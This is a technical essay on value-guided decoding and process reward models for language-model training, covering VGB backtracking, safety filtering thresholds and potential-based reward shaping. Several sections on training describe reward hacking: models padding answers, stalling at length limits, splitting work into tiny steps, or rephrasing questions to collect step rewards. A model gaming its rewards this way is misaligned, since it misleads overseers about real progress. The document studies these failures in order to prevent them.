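If the remaining digits are random, sequences starting with 0 have an average reward of 1/1,024, half that of sequences starting with 1. Beam search with a width of up to 512 prefixes therefore drops every sequence that starts with 0 and gets a reward of 1/512. Sampling in proportion to value picks 0 as the first digit one time in three, and choosing the later digits the same way then leads to the full reward.

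#### How a small error grows

Rohatgi and colleagues show how small errors in the values distort decoding. A model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and an answer succeeds if it contains no *c*. The correct method therefore writes *a* half the time and *b* half the time. If the scorer overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10% but is otherwise exact, the share of *a* rises to 1.1 / (1.1 + 1) = 52.4%.

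In 100 letters, that means an average of 52.4 a's instead of 50. The standard deviation of the count is 5, so the shift is hard to see. In 10,000 letters, the average is 5,238 instead of 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so the shift is nearly five standard deviations. Someone guessing from the count whether a text came from the correct or the distorted method would be right 59% of the time with 100 letters and 99% with 10,000.

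All the answers still succeed, because the scorer assigns zero value to any prefix containing a c. Its errors change which successful answers the system writes. The scorer is never off by more than 10%, but the effect of its errors grows with the square root of the length.

A scorer that lags by one step does more damage. In a second example, each digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward should raise the share of 1s to 73%. The scorer gives each prefix the correct value of the prefix one digit shorter. Each value is wrong by less than a factor of two, but both possible next digits get the same score, so reweighting leaves the share of 1s at 50%.

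#### Why coherent values avoid this

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Reweighting multiplies the model's original probability for the answer by one fraction per token:

score of the new prefix / average of the possible next scores

For a coherent scorer, that average equals the present score, so each numerator cancels with the next denominator, and the whole product reduces to

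score of the finished answer / score before the first token

Only two errors remain, however long the answer is. If no score is off by more than 10%, an answer can be at most 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times as likely as it should be. The scorer in the letter example isn't coherent, so the fractions don't cancel. After a b, the next scores average 5% more than the current one, and after an a they average 4.5% less.

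Like a chained table in baseball, a scorer can be coherent by construction. A developer can train a second language model to imitate successful answers and define

V(prefix + token) = V(prefix) × P(token | second model) / P(token | original model)

The right side equals V(prefix) when averaged over the original model's choices. Rohatgi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such implicit values guided token choices better than separately trained ones, but they note that implicit values may be harder to learn.

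### Going back

The late scorer does contain useful information, because one step later its score shows whether the last digit was a good choice. A system can use this only if it can erase digits. The method that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, VGB, treats writing as a random walk that can add a token or delete the last one. At each move, it gives every option a weight:

- adding a token: P(token | prefix) × V(prefix + token)
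- deleting the last token: V(prefix)

It then chooses an option with probability proportional to its weight. (For the proof, the walk also stays where it is half of the time.)

The letter example shows how this corrects the error. If the present prefix ends in b and has value V, each prefix one letter longer and without a c has a true value of 1.5V. The table shows the options in the middle of an answer:

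| Last letter | Delete it | Add a | Add b |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 48.8% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| a | 51.2% | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The walk adds an *a* too often, but it also deletes an *a* more often than a *b*. For finished answers, the two effects cancel exactly. The walk spends time at each prefix in proportion to the total weight of the links to its neighbours, and a finished answer has only one link, whose weight is the answer's probability under the language model times its final score. If the final scores are exact, finished answers therefore appear in the right proportions in the long run, even if the value estimates for incomplete answers are wrong.

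Errors in the intermediate scores do affect how long the walk takes. If every score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, the number of moves needed grows as H² × (1 + ε)⁴, where H is the answer's length. The H² arises because, with accurate scores, the walk goes backwards as often as forwards, so it needs about H² moves to get H steps from its start. The walk may also stop at an unfinished answer and have to start again, which raises the total to about H³. A known modification brings the total back to H², compared with only H steps for ordinary reweighting.

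VGB has a weaker guarantee if the scores are accurate only on average or the final scores are not exact. Most of the answers it should produce still get a reasonable share of their proper probability, but the number of moves used in the proof grows as H⁵.

#### Why a low Brier score is not enough

Both guarantees limit errors measured as ratios. If a prefix has a true success probability of 0.001 and a scorer gives it 0.01, the error adds only 0.00008 to the expected Brier score but makes the prefix ten times too likely relative to correctly scored prefixes. Such ratio errors matter most on hard problems, where nearly all values are low.

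Rohatgi and colleagues prove that limiting the absolute error isn't enough for efficient decoding. If only one of 2^H possible answers is correct, a scorer could give 0 to every prefix up to half the answer's length and still be off by at most 2^(−H/2). Its scores would provide no guidance over that first half, so any method would have to try an exponential number of prefixes.

#### What the experiments found

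In the main experiment, a small language model had to complete strings of nested brackets so that every bracket was closed correctly. Rohatgi and colleagues gave it the first half of a string with an unusual mix of brackets and trained a scorer on 10,000 of its completions. They then drew 3,000 completions with each method, without giving the methods access to the true final result:

| Method | Average steps | Correct | Different correct answers |
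|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Reweighting by value | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 next tokens | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Always choosing the top-scoring token was the most accurate method here, but it produced few different answers. VGB was nearly as accurate and much more varied. Adding momentum to VGB makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, which cut the number of steps by about 80%.

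If a system can check finished answers, it could repeat ordinary reweighting until it gets a correct one, which would take about 17 / 0.58 = 29 steps. VGB is therefore worth its extra steps only when the mix of answers matters.

A second test measured that mix on 12 beginnings, with exact final scores. VGB matched the correct distribution of opening brackets better than reweighting on all 12, with an average error of 0.25 compared with 0.39. The version with momentum was no better than reweighting. Sampling from the language model until an answer is correct gives exactly the right distribution. VGB was less exact but took about a third fewer steps on these short strings, averaging 416 compared with 604.

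VGB's advantage over reweighting grew with length in the letter task, where Rohatgi and colleagues trained real scorers for answers of 5 to 10 letters. In another task, the scorers learned some positions much later than others, as in the example of the late scorer, and VGB found correct answers faster in actual running time. With Qwen2.5 0.5B writing Python test cases, VGB matched the right distribution of lengths better than reweighting but was no better on the other two measures. None of the tasks exceeded 50 tokens, so there is no direct evidence yet for answers of thousands of tokens, where compounding and the quadratic growth in computation would matter most.

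### Acting on a threshold

A threshold reduces a score to yes or no, so an error matters only if it moves the score across the threshold. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, use such a threshold to make a language model's answers safer. Here the value of a prefix is the probability that the finished answer will be safe. The system draws a token from the model, keeps it if the value of the extended prefix is at least the threshold c, and otherwise draws again.

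They compare this filter with a common form of reweighting that multiplies each token's probability by e^(λV). This depends on the differences between values instead of their ratios, and a larger λ favours safe tokens more strongly. An invented example shows how the two methods treat the same tokens:

| Token | Probability | Value | Filtered, c = 0.5 | Reweighted, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.620 |
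| B | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.305 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.075 |

The filter removes C and leaves the ratio of A to B unchanged. Errors of up to 0.1 in the scores would not change which tokens it removes, because no score lies within 0.1 of the threshold. The reweighted probabilities would change with any error that differs between tokens. Einbinder and colleagues prove that errors of up to η can shift at most tanh(λη/2) of the probability from some tokens to others. With η = 0.1, this limit is 10 percentage points for λ = 2 and 46 points for λ = 10.

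The filter is less affected by scoring errors when most values are well above or below the threshold, and does worse when likely tokens have values near it. Suppose a token with a 40% probability has a true value of 0.52, and the scorer gives it 0.48. The filter then removes the token and moves its 40 points of probability to other tokens, while the same error would hardly change the result of reweighting with λ = 2.

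#### Limiting unnecessary interventions

The filter also changes some answers that would have been safe without it. With exact values, the formula for blown leads in basketball limits how often this happens. An answer that ends safely after its value has dropped below c is like a losing team that once had a win probability above 1 − c. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability p, then

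P(value ever falls below c | safe answer) ≤ [(1 − p) / p] × [c / (1 − c)]

For p = 0.9 and c = 0.3, the filter would interfere with at most 4.8% of the safe answers.

This limit depends on coherent, calibrated values, which a trained scorer may not provide, so Einbinder and colleagues choose c from data. They let the model answer new prompts without the filter, keep the safe answers, and set c so that the filter would interfere with at most a chosen share of them. This guarantee doesn't require an accurate scorer, and neither does the one for the robots' stopping rule.

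#### A test with added noise

Einbinder and colleagues also added random errors to the scores on three sets of prompts. The table shows the share of harmless answers without noise and with the most noise, which had twice the standard deviation of the scores themselves:

| Prompts | No steering | Filter, no noise | Filter, most noise | Reweighting, no noise | Reweighting, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
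| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 87.0% |

The filter produced more harmless answers in 14 of 15 comparisons across all noise levels. Einbinder and colleagues take this as evidence that the filter is more robust, but it already had the advantage without noise. At the highest noise level, the filter lost 2.7 points on average and reweighting lost 1.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

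The reweighting was also very weak in this test, with λ = 0.2. Even a token certain to lead to a safe answer gained only a factor of e^0.2 = 1.22 over one certain to lead to an unsafe answer, so the reweighting had little effect for noise to disrupt. A fairer test of robustness would first raise λ until both methods were equally safe without noise.

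## What does miscalibration do to training with step rewards?

A scoring error during decoding spoils only one answer, but during reinforcement learning it can affect every later answer, because training makes rewarded steps more likely. How much harm it does depends on how the developer turns scores into rewards. If the reward for each step is the change in estimated value, and the true result is used as the final value, errors in the intermediate estimates cancel over a complete run. Several common shortcuts prevent this cancellation, and each rewards a particular kind of bad behaviour.

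### Credit for each play

Baseball analysts measure a player's contribution by win probability added, which is his team's win probability after a play minus its win probability before. Major League Baseball's glossary entry, *Win Probability Added (WPA)*, gives an example from May 2015. Toronto was two runs behind in the bottom of the ninth, with two runners on base and a 43% chance of winning, when Josh Donaldson came to bat. He hit a game-winning home run, so he earned 0.57. Baseball Reference subtracts the same amount from the pitcher.

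Three plays in the bottom of a tied ninth show how these credits add up. The home team starts with a runner on second and two outs. The values come from Tango's table:

| Play | Before | After | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A walk puts runners on first and second | 0.608 | 0.611 | +0.003 |
| An infield single loads the bases | 0.611 | 0.660 | +0.049 |
| A single wins the game | 0.660 | 1 | +0.340 |
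| Total | | | +0.392 |

Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the result minus the starting probability, 1 − 0.608 = 0.392.

A step reward for a language model can have the same form. If U is the scorer's estimate after each step, and Y is the outcome, then

reward for step t = Uₜ − Uₜ₋₁, with Y in place of U after the last step

### Why the errors cancel

Write each estimate as the true value plus an error, U = V + e. The reward for a step before the last is then

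(Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁) + (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

so it is wrong by the change in the error. Over the whole run, every error except the first one cancels, and the total is Y − V₀ − e₀.

If the table's value for runners on first and second were 0.05 too high, the walk would receive +0.053, the infield single −0.001 and the winning single +0.340. The total would still be 0.392, but the batter who loaded the bases would lose credit for a useful hit.

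The remaining error, e₀, is the error in the value estimate made before the model has written anything. It shifts the total of every attempt at that problem equally, so it doesn't affect which attempt looks best. It matters more in sport, where analysts add up credits across games. If the starting forecast is usually too low, the batting side usually gets too much credit, which may explain part of the 62.3 wins of false credit in cricket.

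#### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a more general result. They considered an agent whose next state depends only on its present state and action, and for which a reward counts less by a factor γ for every step it lies in the future. The developer picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds to each step's reward

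F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

The set of optimal policies (rules for choosing actions) then stays the same. The proof is the baseball sum with discounting. Over T steps, the added rewards add up to γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). If the potential is zero at the end, every policy's total changes by the same amount, −Φ(first state).

Win probability added is the case where γ = 1, Φ is the estimated value, and the only original reward is the outcome. The reward for the last step is Y + 0 − U, the outcome minus the last estimate.

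The potential does not have to be accurate, or even sensible, but the theorem has conditions. In runs of finite length, the potential of every final state must be zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. The added reward must also use the same discount as the total. In endless runs, the potential must be bounded, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Ng and colleagues also showed that any other added reward based on transitions between states may make a worse policy optimal, unless the developer knows more about the environment.

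The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly the learner improves. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding a potential produces the same updates as starting the learner with the potential's values. A bad potential therefore acts like a bad first guess. The learner can correct it eventually, but language model training may stop long before then.

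### Where the cancellation fails

Suppose each step earns its raw estimated value instead of the change in value. A correct answer with four steps valued at 0.9 earns 3.6, plus 1 for the result. A wrong answer with 20 steps valued at 0.5 earns 10. The model therefore learns to pad its answers, repeat itself and delay finishing. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) gives the same warning about any bonus given at every step. Averaging the scores removes the direct reward for length, but a model can still raise its average by adding easy steps that are obviously correct.

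Most training runs stop an answer at a maximum length. Suppose the scorer gives a prefix 0.7 when its true value is 0.3. Finishing the answer lowers the model's total reward by 0.4 on average, because the outcome replaces the inflated estimate. If the model rambles until the limit and the developer leaves the last estimate in place, the model keeps that 0.4. So it learns to stall wherever the scorer overrates it. The risk is greater with a scorer that gives longer answers higher scores even when they are no closer to a solution, like the judge in Contextual Early Reward. Counting every unfinished answer as a failure makes the scorer's errors cancel again, but it also makes finishing in time part of the task.

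Clipping step rewards at zero, so that falls in value aren't penalized, lets a model earn reward by making mistakes and correcting them. If a mistake lowers the estimate from 0.8 to 0.3 and the correction restores it, the model earns 0.5 each time it repeats the cycle. Noise in the estimates also earns reward, even without mistakes. If the true value stays constant and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the clipped reward averages 0.056 per step. Twenty steps that make no progress would then earn about 1.1 on average, more than a correct answer does.

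With discounting, a temporary rise in the value estimate can earn reward. If each step's reward is the change in estimated value, and rewards count 10% less with every step, an answer whose estimate rises by 0.4 at the first step and falls by 0.4 at the tenth earns a total reward of 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.9⁹ = 0.245. The model learns to write openings that raise the estimate, even if later steps lower it again.

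The opposite mismatch penalizes length. If the reward is γ times the new estimate minus the old one, and the developer adds the rewards without discounting, each step subtracts 1 − γ times the value it reaches from the total. With γ = 0.99, fifty extra steps subtract 0.4 if the value stays at 0.8 but only 0.1 if it stays at 0.2, so the penalty is largest for the most promising answers. A length penalty may still be useful. *SHAPE* (2026) uses a discount that depends on length to discourage long reasoning that makes little progress.

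A training update can credit a step with all the rewards from that step to the end, or only with its own. In the first case, the rewards from step t onwards add up to Y − Uₜ₋₁. Error in the earlier estimate, Uₜ₋₁, adds noise but doesn't favour one step over another, as with the frozen Temporally Coherent reward model in PPO.

If a step gets only its own reward, the error in the estimate made after that step stays in its credit. The model then learns to write whatever the scorer overrates, perhaps a confident restatement of the plan, while a later step gets the penalty. The overrated walk in the baseball example earned its batter 0.05 in this way. Developers may accept this bias because luck in the rest of the answer doesn't affect a step's own reward.

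### Rewarding progress instead of value

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reported in *Rewarding Progress* that automatically trained PRMs had improved on outcome rewards by only 1% to 2%. They argued that developers were wrong to reward a step's value, which mixes the quality of the step with the promise of the prefix before it. A step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a good position can still have a higher value than one that raises it by 0.20 from a poor position.

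Setlur and colleagues therefore reward the change in success probability, but under a different model, which they call the prover. The reason is that progress measured under the model in training adds nothing new. Reinforcement learning on outcomes already estimates it. Each step's credit in their method is

success probability under the model in training + α × progress under the prover

where α sets the weight of the second term.

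The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. A weak prover fails after every step and a very strong one succeeds after every step, so in both cases the success rate barely changes from one step to the next. One way to make a prover is to let the original model answer K times and keep a correct answer if there is one. If the model succeeds 5% of the time after one step and 10% after another, the best of four attempts succeeds 19% and 34% of the time, so the gap grows from 5 to 16 points. But if the model already succeeds about half the time, the best of 32 attempts nearly always succeeds after either step, and the gap almost disappears.

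Models rewarded with raw values from strong provers only rephrased the question and never solved it. A strong prover succeeds just as often after a restatement, so the restatement gets a high value although it makes no progress.

Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using progress as the reward. Accuracy was more than 7% higher (more than 6% in their abstract) than with outcome rewards alone, and training needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, so a prover can help a model stronger than itself.

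Setlur and colleagues' approach is based on the shaping theorem, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to it. Added up over a whole answer, progress under any prover equals the outcome minus a constant, so crediting every step with that total would amount to plain outcome training. The method can help only because it credits each step separately, which also allows it to favour the wrong step. Suppose the model in training succeeds 60% of the time after step A and 50% after step B, while the prover succeeds 10% and 50% of the time. With α = 1, step B gets 0.3 more credit than step A. Setlur and colleagues therefore require that the prover not disagree too much with the model about which steps are good.

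Later work also rewards a change, but measures it differently. *TACO* (2026) trains models to use tools. It compares whether the model would answer correctly before and after using a tool, and rewards the change. This reward has the form of a potential difference, but the paper claims no guarantee for the full method, because the method applies the reward to whole trajectories and rescales it within groups of answers.

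### More steps for the same work

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) discards the size of the scores. When an answer is wrong, it uses a PRM only to find the first wrong step. Tokens before that step get a reward of 0.5 and the rest get 0, while every token of a correct answer gets 1. The training method then subtracts the average reward of a group of answers to the same problem from each reward.

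Wrong answers can contain a lot of correct work. In a sample of 3,000, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and the correct opening made up 34% of the steps on average. Liu and colleagues also restarted a model from such openings on 30 contest problems. It solved eight that it had failed in all 32 full attempts. This comparison favors the openings, though, because the model got 32 new attempts from each one, or up to 1,024 per problem.

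The PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which tends to score steps too high. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the first step scored below 0.8, rather than 0.5, as the error. On wrong solutions with human labels, this method picked the labeled error step 63% of the time, an earlier step 25% of the time, and a later one 7% of the time. It found no error in the rest. They consider only late detection harmful, because it rewards wrong steps.

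Even so, the model learned to exploit the reward by splitting its work into many small steps. On one algebra problem, it wrote 26 steps, while a model trained with the corrected reward reached the same answer in 4. Splitting can increase the reward when a step contains an error. For example, a 200-token step with an error near the end earns nothing. If the same text is split into ten 20-token steps and the error falls in the eighth, the first seven steps earn the reward on 140 tokens.

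The remedy is to stop the reward some way before the first error. Liu and colleagues leave out as many tokens as the problem statement contains, so most of the small steps just before an error earn nothing. This greatly reduced the number of steps. The table shows average accuracy over eight sets of mathematics problems. GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, is the standard method that rewards only the outcome and compares answers within a group:

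| Training reward | Qwen3 4B Base | Qwen3 8B Base | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Outcome only, without rescaling by the group's spread | 34.0% | 37.0% | 43.3% |
| Average PRM score mixed with the outcome | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Whole correct opening | 34.4% | – | – |
| Shortened correct opening | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

Mixing in raw PRM scores did worse than using no PRM on all three models. The shortened opening did best. Liu and colleagues also leave out the rescaling, so the fairest comparison is with the second row, which gives a gain of 1.0 to 1.5 points. On the 8-billion-parameter model, most of the gain comes from a single contest, where accuracy was 12.9% instead of 6.7%. Without that contest, the gain is 0.3 points.

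The reward for correct openings can also favor a safe opening over an approach that sometimes solves the problem. A risky approach that succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise fails at the first step earns 0.3 on average, while a safe opening that leads nowhere earns up to 0.5 every time. Raising the reward from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the smaller base model's average accuracy to 33.0%, below its accuracy with outcome rewards alone. The method still relies on the model to label its steps, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness.

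Liu and colleagues clipped negative credit for correct openings to zero. This raised average accuracy by 0.8 points for the instruction-tuned model but lowered it by 0.7 and 0.8 points for the two base models.

### Tying step rewards to the outcome

Another way to stop a model from collecting rewards for extra steps is to make the rewards add up to a forecast of the result. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, do this with Conditional Reward Modeling. Their scorer estimates h, the probability that the current step is the first to go irreparably wrong, given that all the earlier ones were sound. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that nothing has gone wrong after T steps is

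S(T) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

The reward for each step is ln(1 − h), so the rewards add up to ln S(T). With h = 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20, the rewards are −0.105, −0.051 and −0.223. They sum to −0.380, which is ln(0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8), or ln 0.684.

No step can earn more than zero, so padding never raises the total. Ordinary PRM scores can be above zero. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on an ordinary PRM's scores without checking the final answers, the rewards rose while accuracy fell. The model had learned to repeat itself, in one case writing "Sum of the first 9 terms" over and over.

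The table compares several rewards on six sets of mathematics problems. PURE values a step by the lowest reward still to come instead of the sum, and Prime keeps updating its reward model during training:

| Reward | Final answers checked? | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | no | 71.6% | 10.0% | 36.9% |
| PURE | no | 76.0% | 26.6% | 42.2% |
| Conditional Reward Modeling | no | 77.8% | 43.3% | 48.5% |
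| Prime | yes | 81.2% | 26.6% | 44.5% |
| PURE | yes | 82.4% | 23.3% | 46.7% |
| Conditional Reward Modeling | yes | 80.4% | 33.3% | 49.7% |

Conditional Reward Modeling clearly beat the ordinary PRM when training without checked answers. The averages are somewhat uncertain because each AIME set has only 30 problems. The fall from 43.3% to 33.3% after adding checked answers is a difference of three problems.

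It is less clear why the method works. Zhang and colleagues also tried taking the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's scores, which likewise makes every reward zero or negative, but accuracy on MATH-500 was only 71.4%, the same as with 1 − h without the logarithm. Answers became much shorter in these variants, although a positive reward per step should have encouraged longer ones. So the sign of the reward cannot be the whole explanation.

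The final score S(T) is also the scorer's estimate. The errors in the intermediate scores cancel, but unless answers are checked, the error in S(T) remains, and a model can still learn to write finished answers that the scorer overrates. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses the same cancellation to save work. Its step rewards add up to the finished answer's score, so it scores only that answer. But the shaping theorem doesn't guarantee that adding this score leaves the best policy unchanged, because the potential at the end isn't zero.

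S(t) starts at 1 on every problem, however hard, and can only fall, so it isn't a forecast of success partway through an answer. A coherent forecast would start low on a hard problem and could rise after a good step. The method also assumes that an answer never recovers from an error, but reasoning models often do recover.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) drops the assumption that a solution cannot recover from an error. At each step, its scorer estimates the chance that a sound solution goes wrong and the chance that a flawed one recovers. Suppose the first step is sound with probability 0.8. At the second step, a sound solution stays sound with probability 0.9 and a flawed one recovers with probability 0.5. The chance that the solution is sound after two steps is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, compared with 0.72 without recovery. In training, a correct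 final answer can therefore count as evidence either that every step was sound or that the model made an error and later fixed it.

### Training makes the estimates stale

Training changes the continuation policy, which changes the true values. Suppose a model succeeds 30% of the time after starting a problem with algebra and 50% after starting with trial and error, and a scorer learns both numbers perfectly. After some training, the model succeeds 80% of the time with algebra and 55% with trial and error. Without an update, the scorer still rates trial and error 20 percentage points higher, even though algebra is now the better opening.

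Training with the outdated scorer keeps moving the model towards trial and error if updates credit each step only with its own change in value. If each step also gets credit for all later changes, up to the true result, algebra correctly receives 0.25 more than trial and error on average.

A scorer can also become stale because the text it scores changes. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that a model in training writes prefixes less and less like those the scorer was trained on, so the scorer has to extrapolate. This also affects PRMs that score correctness, but their target, the correctness of a step, stays the same even when their inputs change. This fixed target is an advantage of using a frozen PRM to find the first error, as Liu and colleagues do.

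An obvious response to miscalibration is to keep updating the scorer with new rollouts, but sources disagree about whether the shaping theorem allows this. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the theorem's guarantee still holds when the potential changes over time. *Length Value Model* (2026), whose model predicts how much of an answer is left, recommends a frozen potential because the standard guarantee does not directly cover one that changes along with the policy.

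Intermediate values cancel in the sum of step rewards if the value subtracted on leaving a state is the same one that was added on reaching it. A developer can ensure this by scoring each complete answer with one version of the scorer and updating the scorer only between batches. Problems arise if the scorer changes partway through an answer, or if the learner reuses rewards from an older version as though they were new.

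Experiments give only indirect evidence on whether freezing or updating the scorer works better. Setlur and colleagues' provers became weaker than the model in training within a few updates, yet the frozen scorers trained on them kept helping. The researchers expected updating the prover to increase the benefit but could not test it. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison with checked answers, the frozen Conditional Reward Modeling scorer averaged 49.7% and the continually updated Prime 44.5%. The methods differ in much more than updating, so the gap doesn't show that freezing is better. A fair test would train the same model twice with the same scorer, frozen in one run and updated in the other, but none of these experiments did that.

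Liu and colleagues note that training a scorer alongside the model takes more memory and may require extra rollouts from the middle of answers. The developer could use fewer resources by freezing the scorer and measuring how stale it has become. Running eight rollouts from each of 200 current prefixes takes 1,600 completions, and the noise in those rollouts adds at most about 1.3 percentage points to the standard error of the scorer's average error. The developer could then retrain the scorer only when that average error has grown too large.
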